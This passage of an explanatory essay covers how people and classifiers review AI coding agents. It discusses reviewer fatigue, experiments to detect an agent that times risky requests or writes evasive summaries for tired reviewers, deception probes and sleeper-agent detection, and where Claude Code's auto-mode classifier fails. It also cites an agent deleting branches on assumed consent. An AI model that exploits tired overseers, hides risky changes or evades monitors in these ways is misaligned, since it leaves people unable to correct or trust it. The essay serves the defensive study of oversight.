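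Summary length makes no difference to the catch rate among tasks of the same difficulty, although the catch rate in the bottom row is nearly halved for long summaries. Hard tasks produce both long summaries and tired reviewers, so the two appear together even if neither affects the other.

Sorting tasks by difficulty solves the problem in this example because there are only two levels and the team knows each task's level. Real tasks differ in ways that nobody records, such as how well the reviewer knows a library or whether their previous meeting went badly, and an analyst can adjust only for what is in the log.

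The reviewer can also influence the agent. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues wrote long prompts when thinking about a task and short ones, such as a bare request to do it, when not. A vague request leaves the agent to fill in more for itself, which may lead it to change more files and explain more. Bulky output and careless review would then appear together in the log, even though the carelessness came first.

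### Randomising when requests arrive and who reviews them

Random assignment solves this problem by making the agent's behaviour independent of everything else that affects review. To test timing, a team could put a scheduler between the agent and the reviewer. Of the requests that can wait, the scheduler would deliver a random half immediately and the rest at random times over the next few hours. Hard tasks, unfamiliar libraries and bad meetings should then be about equally common in both groups. If reviewers catch fewer faults in the requests delivered immediately, the agent's timing is the cause.

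Planted errors alone could miss the most worrying kind of timing. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, of which ten are risky, and sends exactly those ten when the reviewer is busiest. Say that the reviewer catches 5% of faults at busy moments and 17% otherwise. Errors planted at random across all 100 requests would show a catch rate of

0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 17% = 15.8%

If one in ten random deliveries also falls at a busy moment, the random schedule has the same 15.8% catch rate, and the experiment shows no difference. Yet reviewers catch only 5% of the agent's own faults when the agent chooses the moment. The team could discover this only by auditing the finished work for real faults and comparing how many of them reviewers caught on each schedule. The scheduler still helps, because it delivers half of the risky requests at moments the agent did not choose.

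This design would also miss harm that affects the whole day. An agent that sends hundreds of needless prompts tires the reviewer for every request, whichever schedule delivered it. To detect that effect, a team would have to randomise whole days, for example by limiting the number of prompts on some days and not others. There are far fewer days than requests, so the experiment would take much longer.

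The team can also randomly assign some changes to the usual reviewer and others to colleagues who have seen none of the agent's messages. If the colleagues catch more problems, the agent's messages could be responsible, but so could the usual reviewer's workload. Giving the agent's summary to a random half of the colleagues would isolate the summary's effect. If the agent can request specific reviewers, comparing its choices with random assignment would show whether the reviewers it requests tend to be more lenient.

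Agents usually ask when they need an answer, so a harmful schedule doesn't imply that the agent intended harm. The team can fix the schedule either way.

### How many planted errors an experiment needs

Anthropic's figures of 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts provide a useful example. Imagine that reviewers catch 17% of planted errors on a random schedule and 5% on the agent's. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of planted errors needed in each group is approximately

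n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p is their average. With p₁ = 0.17, p₂ = 0.05 and p = 0.11, the top of the fraction is about 1.518 and the bottom is 0.0144, so n is about 105. The whole experiment needs about 210 planted errors.

A team of five developers who each met one planted error a day would finish the experiment in 42 working days, or about two months. At one a week, they would need 42 weeks, and the company might have replaced the model by then. If each planted error takes a developer ten minutes to check, the experiment will take 35 hours of work in total.

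This is also an unusually large difference. If the agent's schedule lowered the catch rate by half as much, from 17% to 11%, the team would need about 525 planted errors in each group, five times as many. A small team can therefore detect a very large drop in the catch rate but will probably miss a moderate one, so finding no significant difference after two months would not show that the agent is harmless.

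The calculation treats each planted error as independent, which is reasonable if the scheduler mixes both schedules for every developer. It would be too optimistic if the team put some developers on one schedule and the rest on the other, because one person's results resemble each other. If each developer reviews m planted errors and the correlation between results from the same person is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

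1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 21 planted errors each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2, so each group would need ten developers instead of five.

The company that makes an agent could collect 210 results from its customers in an afternoon. It is best placed to run the experiment, but it also has a commercial interest in the outcome. An outside body with access to the scheduler and the raw results could reduce that conflict of interest.

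### Testing whether an agent adapts to a tired user

To call the behaviour deliberate, an investigator would need evidence that it varies with the reviewer's state in a way that serves a consistent aim. Mitchell and colleagues propose a new "style-fatigue" analysis to look for the variation, though not the aim. It compares an agent's style with signs of fatigue in its user, which could include quicker approvals, fewer questions or a long time since the last break. They report no data from it, so nobody yet knows whether agents show such a pattern or whether the test could reliably find one.

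If the test used logs, it would have the same problem as the long summaries, because the work itself changes over a session. Tired users also write differently, and a language model responds to that difference. Even if fatigue did cause the change in style, the agent might only be sparing a tired user unnecessary reading.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Investigators would give the agent the same finished task many times, with conversation histories that differ only in how tired the user seems. In half the runs, the work would include a risky change that the user would probably refuse. They would record how often the agent's summary mentions the most important change in its opening lines. The table gives invented results for two agents.

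| | User seems alert | User seems tired | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate agent, harmless change | 90% | 70% | −20 points |
| Considerate agent, risky change | 90% | 70% | −20 points |
| Strategic agent, harmless change | 90% | 70% | −20 points |
| Strategic agent, risky change | 90% | 40% | −50 points |

Both agents write less informative summaries for tired users, but only the strategic agent does so to a much greater degree when there is something to hide. The additional 30 points are the evidence that it is selective. The test doesn't require a human to read the summaries under time pressure, so investigators could run it thousands of times and detect small differences.

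Such a result could still reflect a habit from training, so investigators would have to repeat the test in situations unlike those in training. A capable model might also detect that the fatigue is staged and tailor its summary to what the investigators seem to want.

### Reading a model's reasoning and internal activity

Evidence about purpose might come more directly from inside the model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an investigator can search it for plans to exploit an inattentive user. Finding such a plan would be strong evidence, but its absence would be weak evidence because written reasoning does not always reflect what drove a model's actions, according to research cited by Mitchell and colleagues. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts to examine five sources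 of information about models, including behaviour, written reasoning and internal activity. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers train it on labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, to tell them apart. They often measure its performance by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. AUROC is 100% for a perfect probe and 50% for guessing.

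Wen and colleagues tested whether an existing probe could detect the misleading output that their own training had produced. MacDiarmid and others had trained that probe on a tiny dataset in which a model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The probe scored 99.3% at detecting flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write such programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Wen and colleagues replaced the probe's simple comparison with a small neural network and searched for the best settings. This version still worked on the sleeper agent but did no better than chance on their RLHF-trained model.

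A likely reason is that the sleeper agent switches between two modes, and the probe can detect the switch. A model that learned to write convincing programs may have no separate mode for deception and may not internally represent that a program is wrong. If so, the result suggests that a probe for deliberate deception will miss cases where habits the model learned in training weaken review. It doesn't show whether the probe would detect a model that deliberately exploited a tired reviewer.

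More recent work gives mixed results. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes for lying on eight models that researchers had trained to pursue hidden goals and deny them. The main probe had a median AUROC of 0.91, and three other probe designs did about as well. All four did worst on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, scoring 0.60 to 0.64. The models' own reports of whether they had lied also had a median of 0.91, so the main probe did no better than those reports on typical models in this set.

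Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, whereas picking the best probe for each type of deception would have improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations use a probe made for the kind of deception they fear. That advice is hard to follow here because it would first require realistic examples of an agent choosing its moment or its wording to exploit a reviewer, and no study has produced a collection of them.

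Existing probes also look mainly for lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-tested eight earlier probes and notes that researchers presented some of them as deception detectors although the training data had in effect taught them to detect lies. It reports that such detectors can fail when a model is playing a role and can rely on spurious correlations. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag an accurate request that arrives when the reviewer is poorly placed to check it.

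Models in these studies may be easier to catch than a capable agent would be. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers prompted some models to lie and trained others to hide a behaviour. The trained models discussed the hidden behaviour openly in their reasoning and denied it only when asked. The researchers did not train models to evade the detectors, but they consider doing so an important next step.

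Even a fairly good probe would produce mostly false alarms if deliberate interference is rare. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.91, and its scores for honest and deceptive sessions follow bell curves of equal width. If investigators set it to flag 1% of honest sessions, it would catch about a third of deceptive ones. If 10 of 10,000 sessions involved deliberate interference, the probe would flag about three of those and 100 honest ones. Its alarms could help investigators choose which sessions to examine, but no single alarm would justify accusing the agent.

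### What it costs to monitor reviewers

All of these methods except the tests of the model itself involve recording how people work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Airports already use screening data this way. European Union rules require additional training for screeners whose hit rate on planted images falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Buser and colleagues recommend that scores have a reliability of at least 0.8 before they carry such consequences. In the final half-year of their data, 82% of screeners had seen fewer than the 324 images needed to reach that reliability, so decisions based on their scores would have depended too much on luck.

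Some kinds of surveillance also seem to reveal little. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded heart and breathing data with a smartwatch and eye movements with smart glasses. The watch data did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones, and the eye data were not a reliable marker. An employer would learn more by planting a few errors and checking whether reviewers catch them than by using either device.

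Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it projected the threat onto a bag.

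The effect on scores was smaller than these figures suggest. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the rest of the contents were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through solid objects were not. The researchers estimated that without the badly aligned images, the miss rate at the airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. Planted faults in code could be easier to recognise, particularly if one program writes them all in the same style. If the agent can read the altered copy, it might recognise them too, and could then point them out to the reviewer without mentioning its own faults.

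Measures also tend to become less useful once people have a reason to aim for them (Goodhart's law). A developer whose manager tracks review time can leave the review window open during lunch. One who needs to show disagreement can reject a few harmless changes each week, and one who must ask for evidence can request a log and not read it. Catch rates on planted errors are harder to fake, but reviewers who will lose a bonus for missing them have reason to search for the kinds of error the company usually plants rather than other kinds.

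The timing experiments do not require anyone to rate individual reviewers. The scheduler can give each developer a random code, so the team can compare results across schedules without seeing names. This would remove much of the incentive to game the tests, but in a team of five, colleagues could often guess whose code was whose.

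## Whether to automate routine review or support human reviewers

An organisation whose reviewers miss most of the dangerous requests can act before it knows why they miss them. It can automate routine decisions, as Anthropic has done in Claude Code, or change the reviewers' work so that they catch more, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

### An automated check in place of the prompt

In Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts, a second language model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. Anthropic exempts actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files. It also exempts edits to project files, because the developer can inspect and undo them later. The second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Its first stage makes a fast yes-or-no decision and is biased towards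 blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decisions to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an outsider may have planted instructions. When Anthropic restored both, the classifier caught fewer overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and that the agent's framing influenced the decision, but the test did not distinguish between these explanations.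 The classifier missed the fewest overeager actions when Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

In the study of how often people refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic gave the classifier the same 1,053 commands as the human testers. The classifier blocked 937 (89%), while the testers refused 143 (13.6%). The classifier's block rate stayed level regardless of session length. Anthropic also reports how often the classifier and the testers disagreed, so readers can work out how many commands both stopped and how many neither did.

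| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring a person's approval as well would have stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Asking people to approve every command therefore adds very little when a classifier this good is already in place, at least with paid testers working on code that was not their own.

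Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm.

Anthropic benefits commercially when its agent stops less often. Among its business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes offered for review. These users also chose their mode, so the difference may partly reflect who chose it. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety start-up, did some of the testing by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

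### What the classifier misses

When Anthropic described the design in March 2026, it also reported that the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 overeager actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

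In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" without mentioning a command that overwrites the code's shared history.

The miss rate also depends on how many interruptions Anthropic was willing to cause. Anthropic measured the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions from its own employees.

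| Version of the classifier | Harmless actions blocked, per 10,000 | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 850 | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 40 | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. A tired reviewer who stops questioning odd commands makes a similar tradeoff, but Anthropic made its choice once, based on measured error rates, and published the result.

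The exemption for edits inside the project leaves a larger gap. If an agent removes the limit on failed password attempts from the login code, the edit does not reach the classifier. Auto mode therefore replaces human approval of actions but leaves whoever reads the finished code to find silent defects. It may also add to that person's work. According to Anthropic, the engineering company Nuro runs agents overnight in auto mode and has their finished changes ready for review by morning. If developers submit 25% more changes and reviewers have no more time to read them, each change gets 20% less review time on average.

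Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves rather than rely on auto mode. Its engineers wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. The 13.6% catch rate suggests that few people do.

### Whether automated reviewers can be overloaded

A classifier does not get tired, but it may still do worse when it has too much to judge at once. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, tested this with language models that act as judges. In one task, the judge read an attempt to replicate a piece of AI research and decided whether it met each of 116 criteria. Experts had already graded the same work. The researchers measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa:

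kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A single judge that returned all 116 verdicts in one run scored 0.604. When the researchers divided the criteria among separate runs of the same model, each given the whole submission, the score rose to 0.789. Dividing the criteria also multiplied the total computation, so as a control they gave the single judge the same total, and it scored 0.598. The single judge did worse because of the number of verdicts it had to return at once, rather than a lack of computation.

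In a related test, overloaded judges reported leaving between 73% and 84% of their decisions unchecked. An AI's report about itself may be wrong, but these reports suggest that the judges often failed at the first step of the catch-rate model, looking at the evidence.

Splitting the work into smaller pieces did not always help. Judging criteria in groups of 32 gave a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for judging them one at a time, at a small fraction of the cost. Splitting also did not help when the judge was not overloaded. On 22 questions about the quality of clinical trials, it helped a weaker model but made little difference to two stronger ones. A capable model also did not get worse at checking code when it had 64 separate patches to read, because it could judge each patch independently.

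Akinwande and colleagues also found that overload made the judges easier to mislead. A favourable description of unchanged work could lead an overloaded judge to accept more requirements that the work did not meet. Dividing the task removed much of this effect, but it gave less protection against a description that argued persuasively for each requirement. Adding a second model to argue the opposite case helped against such descriptions. Human evaluators are also vulnerable to overload and persuasive arguments.

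Auto mode avoids some of this because its classifier judges one action at a time and never reads the agent's argument. A company would have neither protection if it gave one model a forty-file change to review, along with a long list of requirements and the agent's summary. Checking may also become harder as models improve, for instance if a more capable agent writes commands whose effects the classifier cannot predict.

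Wang and colleagues' more basic objection is that an attack that works on one language model may also work on the model guarding it. They accept that a model can judge narrow, well-defined cases, but consider it unreliable for open-ended ones. Removing untrusted text, as Anthropic does, answers part of this objection, but a classifier and an agent from the same company could still make the same mistakes.

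### Asking people fewer questions

The strongest argument for keeping people involved is that they know things the agent doesn't. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent's instructions leave out some information, such as how much risk the user accepts or which files matter to a colleague. No model can recover this information by reasoning harder. Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents that could ask for clarification succeeded at up to 74% more tasks. In April 2026, they found that none of 21 products relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. Claude Code's default check now does much of this, and it typically fails by reaching a wrong conclusion about consent, which is the kind of failure they predict.

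One recommendation is to have an automated filter handle the clear cases and a person decide the rest. Signal detection theory suggests why this could work well. People miss rare faults partly because they are rare, and the filter makes faults more common among the requests that remain.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. The reviewer has the same skill as in the earlier calculation (d′ = 2) and considers missing a dangerous action as bad as refusing a safe one. The filter has the error rates that Anthropic reported for its classifier.

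| Actions sent to the reviewer | Requests | Share that are dangerous | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 1% | 1.0 of 10 |
| Those the first stage flags | 93 | 10% | 4.3 of 10 |
| Those both stages flag | 12 | 68% | 7.6 of 10 |

The more cautious filter sends the reviewer more of the dangerous actions, but the reviewer stops fewer of them because they arrive among so many false alarms. If the full classifier blocked everything it flagged, it would stop 8.3 of the ten dangerous actions. Allowing the reviewer to overrule it lets through 0.7 of those, along with about three of the four harmless actions it had blocked. This case favours the reviewer, because a harmless action that fools a classifier probably looks dangerous to a person too, so the reviewer would judge these actions less accurately than ordinary ones.

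Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar under the names "bounded autonomy" and "batch review". The organisation decides in advance what the agent may do alone, and the agent finishes a logical unit of work before presenting it for review. Nobody has yet compared how often the same reviewers catch faults in batch review and when prompted about each action. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands, which is encouraging but indirect evidence for batch review. But a batch can hide a fault, as happened with the forty files presented under one confident summary. A sensible batch groups changes that a person has to understand together, such as every change to how passwords work.

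### Recorded judgements, breaks and separate roles

Another way to protect reviewers' judgement is to have them record it before they see the AI's. A reviewer might list the files that a change to the login code should touch, then compare that list with what the agent did. Techniques like this, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think when they make a decision. Mitchell and colleagues build here on research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users like the resulting systems less.

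Having reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the AI's work is the best tested of the proposals, although not with agents' work, and it may not be enough. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' long study all gave their own estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer, yet doing further research still made them more confident in its errors. Because they all gave an estimate first, the study cannot show whether they would have done worse without one. A written judgement probably helps most when it is specific enough for the agent's work to contradict it.

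No experiment has tested whether breaks help reviewers catch more of an agent's harmful requests, and the evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. Half an hour of rest restored the performance of Mackworth's participants, who watched for rare events. The Swedish nurses, who talked to each caller, rated cases no differently just before and just after a break. Approving prompts all afternoon seems closer to Mackworth's task than to the nurses' work. Even if breaks help, they would do little about the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved early in their sessions, before they had time to tire.

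Rotation is so far only a proposal. Mitchell and colleagues would move people between tasks, and between versions of the same task with and without AI, to limit fatigue and keep their skills in use. People could also work on long or risky tasks in shifts. But after each handover, the new reviewer, like Bainbridge's plant operators, would need time to learn what has already happened.

Mitchell and colleagues do not test their advice that people who gain from an approval should not grant it, or their proposal that employers drop productivity targets that penalize careful review. Separating the roles can also be difficult because an independent reviewer may not know what a change was for, whereas the developer who asked for it does. One solution is to let the developer settle questions about intent and have a colleague decide whether a risky change is safe.

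### Studies of interfaces for oversight work

Two studies examined how people experience oversight when it is part of their job. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 experienced graders. The graders had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 answers to test questions, less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most of the reviewers began by marking every answer again, but they found this slow and frustrating and concluded that they didn't have enough time. They then looked for subsets worth checking, such as answers with no points or full points, or cases where a mistake by the AI might cause a student to fail. Some chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which would make the work more pleasant, but there is no reason to expect the AI's errors to be concentrated in those answers.

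Working in groups of three, the graders then designed interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it drew them back into marking. They kept only a button to finish the task. One group separated finding errors from correcting them. Others added filters, reminders to take a break or stop, and a page for sharing odd answers with colleagues. Two groups gave the AI a friendly character, which Faas and colleagues warn may increase bias. Nobody tested the designs or counted how many marking errors the graders caught.

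A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors on a university statistics course through three months of real oversight work. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on how the assistant had behaved. The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything.

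After about two months, the researchers made six changes.

| Change | How the tutors received it |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | Valued, and made the work less monotonous |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Valued, and created a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Valued, but too infrequent |
| One revision of the assistant, based on their feedback | Welcome, but tutors wanted continuous changes |
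| Saving conversations for later | Little discussed, and partly used to prepare talks with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Little discussed, with some use as a direct way to correct problems |

All but one of the tutors reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, but they had used the new interface for only about three weeks, and there was no comparison group. Like the workshops, the study measured how the work felt to people, not how many faults they found. Interest and community may well help reviewers stay attentive, but neither study shows that they do.

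The study's most useful finding for oversight in general is that the tutors did not know what counted as good behaviour by the assistant, a problem no interface could fix. One tutor judged a feature to be a problem in one conversation and its opposite to be a problem in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that someone responsible for the system has to choose the standard. Without one, reviewers cannot be consistent, and nobody can calculate a catch rate because there is no agreed list of faults. Planted errors would not solve this, since whoever plants them must first decide what an error is.

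### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for certain uses in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the Act's rule on human oversight as amended in 2026. Under this rule, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable the people assigned to oversight to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

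The law requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from some biometric identification systems before anybody acts on it, though it allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks are important because two people who watched the same automation together missed as much as one person did.

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the same two dates for the oversight rule. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards specifying the duties were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published one, on quality management,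 and were still developing the rest.

The AI Act's duty concerning automation bias may require little in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. That approach is unlikely to work, since neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias in research on the subject. The duty also falls on the provider, who controls the interface, while the organisation that uses the system controls the reviewers' workload and working environment. That organisation must assign competent people, but Article 14 does not oblige it to make them aware of the bias.

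Enforcement would be difficult too. One wrong approval does not prove automation bias, and for many decisions nobody can be sure what the unbiased answer would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier want Article 14 to be read as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias, with standards that refer to current research and hold both parties responsible. They also warn that a provider could comply by encouraging reviewers to distrust everything, which would harm the people wrongly refused as a result.

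Neither Article 14 of the EU's *AI Act* nor the Act's list of banned practices mentions AI systems that shape their reviewers' working conditions. The nearest ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers harmful manipulation and deception. It might cover a product that tricked reviewers into approving something dangerous, but it would be much harder to apply to an accurate request that arrives at a bad moment or a true summary that is too long to read. Article 14 fits better because it requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively, and they can hardly do that if the system exhausts them. But this reading is untested, and a coding agent that edits an ordinary company's login page would probably not count as high-risk.

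### Who sets the schedule, the summary and the threshold

Whether to automate review or support human reviewers depends on which decisions need a person. A classifier can usually tell whether a command will delete branches from a shared server, but a person is needed to settle whether a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" meant those branches. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, the agent went ahead with the deletion. People are also needed to choose between acceptable designs, decide how much risk to take, and set the standard for the reviewers' work. Few of the approval prompts in an ordinary coding session involve such decisions. The evidence therefore favours automating most single approvals so that reviewers can concentrate on plans, unclear instructions, irreversible actions and finished code.

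Dividing review between automated systems and humans protects it only if the agent under review does not control the division. An agent that decides what to ask humans, when to ask and how to describe the work can still weaken the few decisions left to them.

| Condition | If the agent controls it | If something outside the agent controls it | Cost of outside control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Requests arrive whenever the agent makes them, even if the reviewer is busy | A scheduler holds requests that can wait until a pause or an agreed time | The agent may wait, or build further on a mistake |
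| Summary | The agent chooses what comes first and what to omit | Software lists the changes from the actual record, with risky kinds at the top | The reader gets less explanation and perhaps a longer list |
| Threshold for asking | The agent judges which actions deserve a question | Fixed rules and a separate classifier decide | Rules miss some unclear cases and block some harmless work |

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to think about the second arrangement by treating oversight as a computer system that needs its own security. Its diagram separates the AI system from the software that supports its overseers, and marks a boundary between the AI and the overseers where the level of authority changes. On this view, an agent's summary is input from a less trusted source. Hundreds of needless prompts from an agent, whether or not anyone intended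 them, would resemble a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by flooding it with requests.

Ditz and colleagues adopt four requirements for an effective overseer: enough knowledge, the power to intervene, control over one's own actions, and the right motivation. An agent's summary affects the overseer's knowledge, and the fatigue caused by its prompts affects the overseer's control over their own actions. Ditz and colleagues analyze threats but report no experiment, so their work cannot show how much protection the boundary would give.

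Outside control can help whether fatigue, training or strategy weakened review. For example, auto mode removes the agent's prose, which is one of the few such measures a company has tested.

The agent would keep some influence because it still writes the code and can make a change larger or more tangled than necessary. A strategic agent that lost control of the schedule might do that. Complete outside control would also waste what the agent knows. It may be the only one to notice that an instruction has two meanings, and a question at that point is worth an interruption. A reasonable compromise is to decide outside the agent, at least, which actions always need a check and which facts every summary must contain, and let the agent add questions up to a limit. Without the limit, an agent could learn to ask too much, as Cursor's did when questions carried no penalty.

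Whoever controls these settings from outside also has interests. Anthropic chose the threshold for its own classifier, and fewer interruptions make its product more attractive. But it lets users add rules for actions the classifier must never allow, and lets an organisation's administrators switch auto mode off. An organisation that wanted an independent threshold could set one by estimating how much it would lose from a missed dangerous action compared with a blocked harmless one. It could then compare how the same tasks go when the agent controls the requests on some days and a scheduler controls them on others, which no published study has done.
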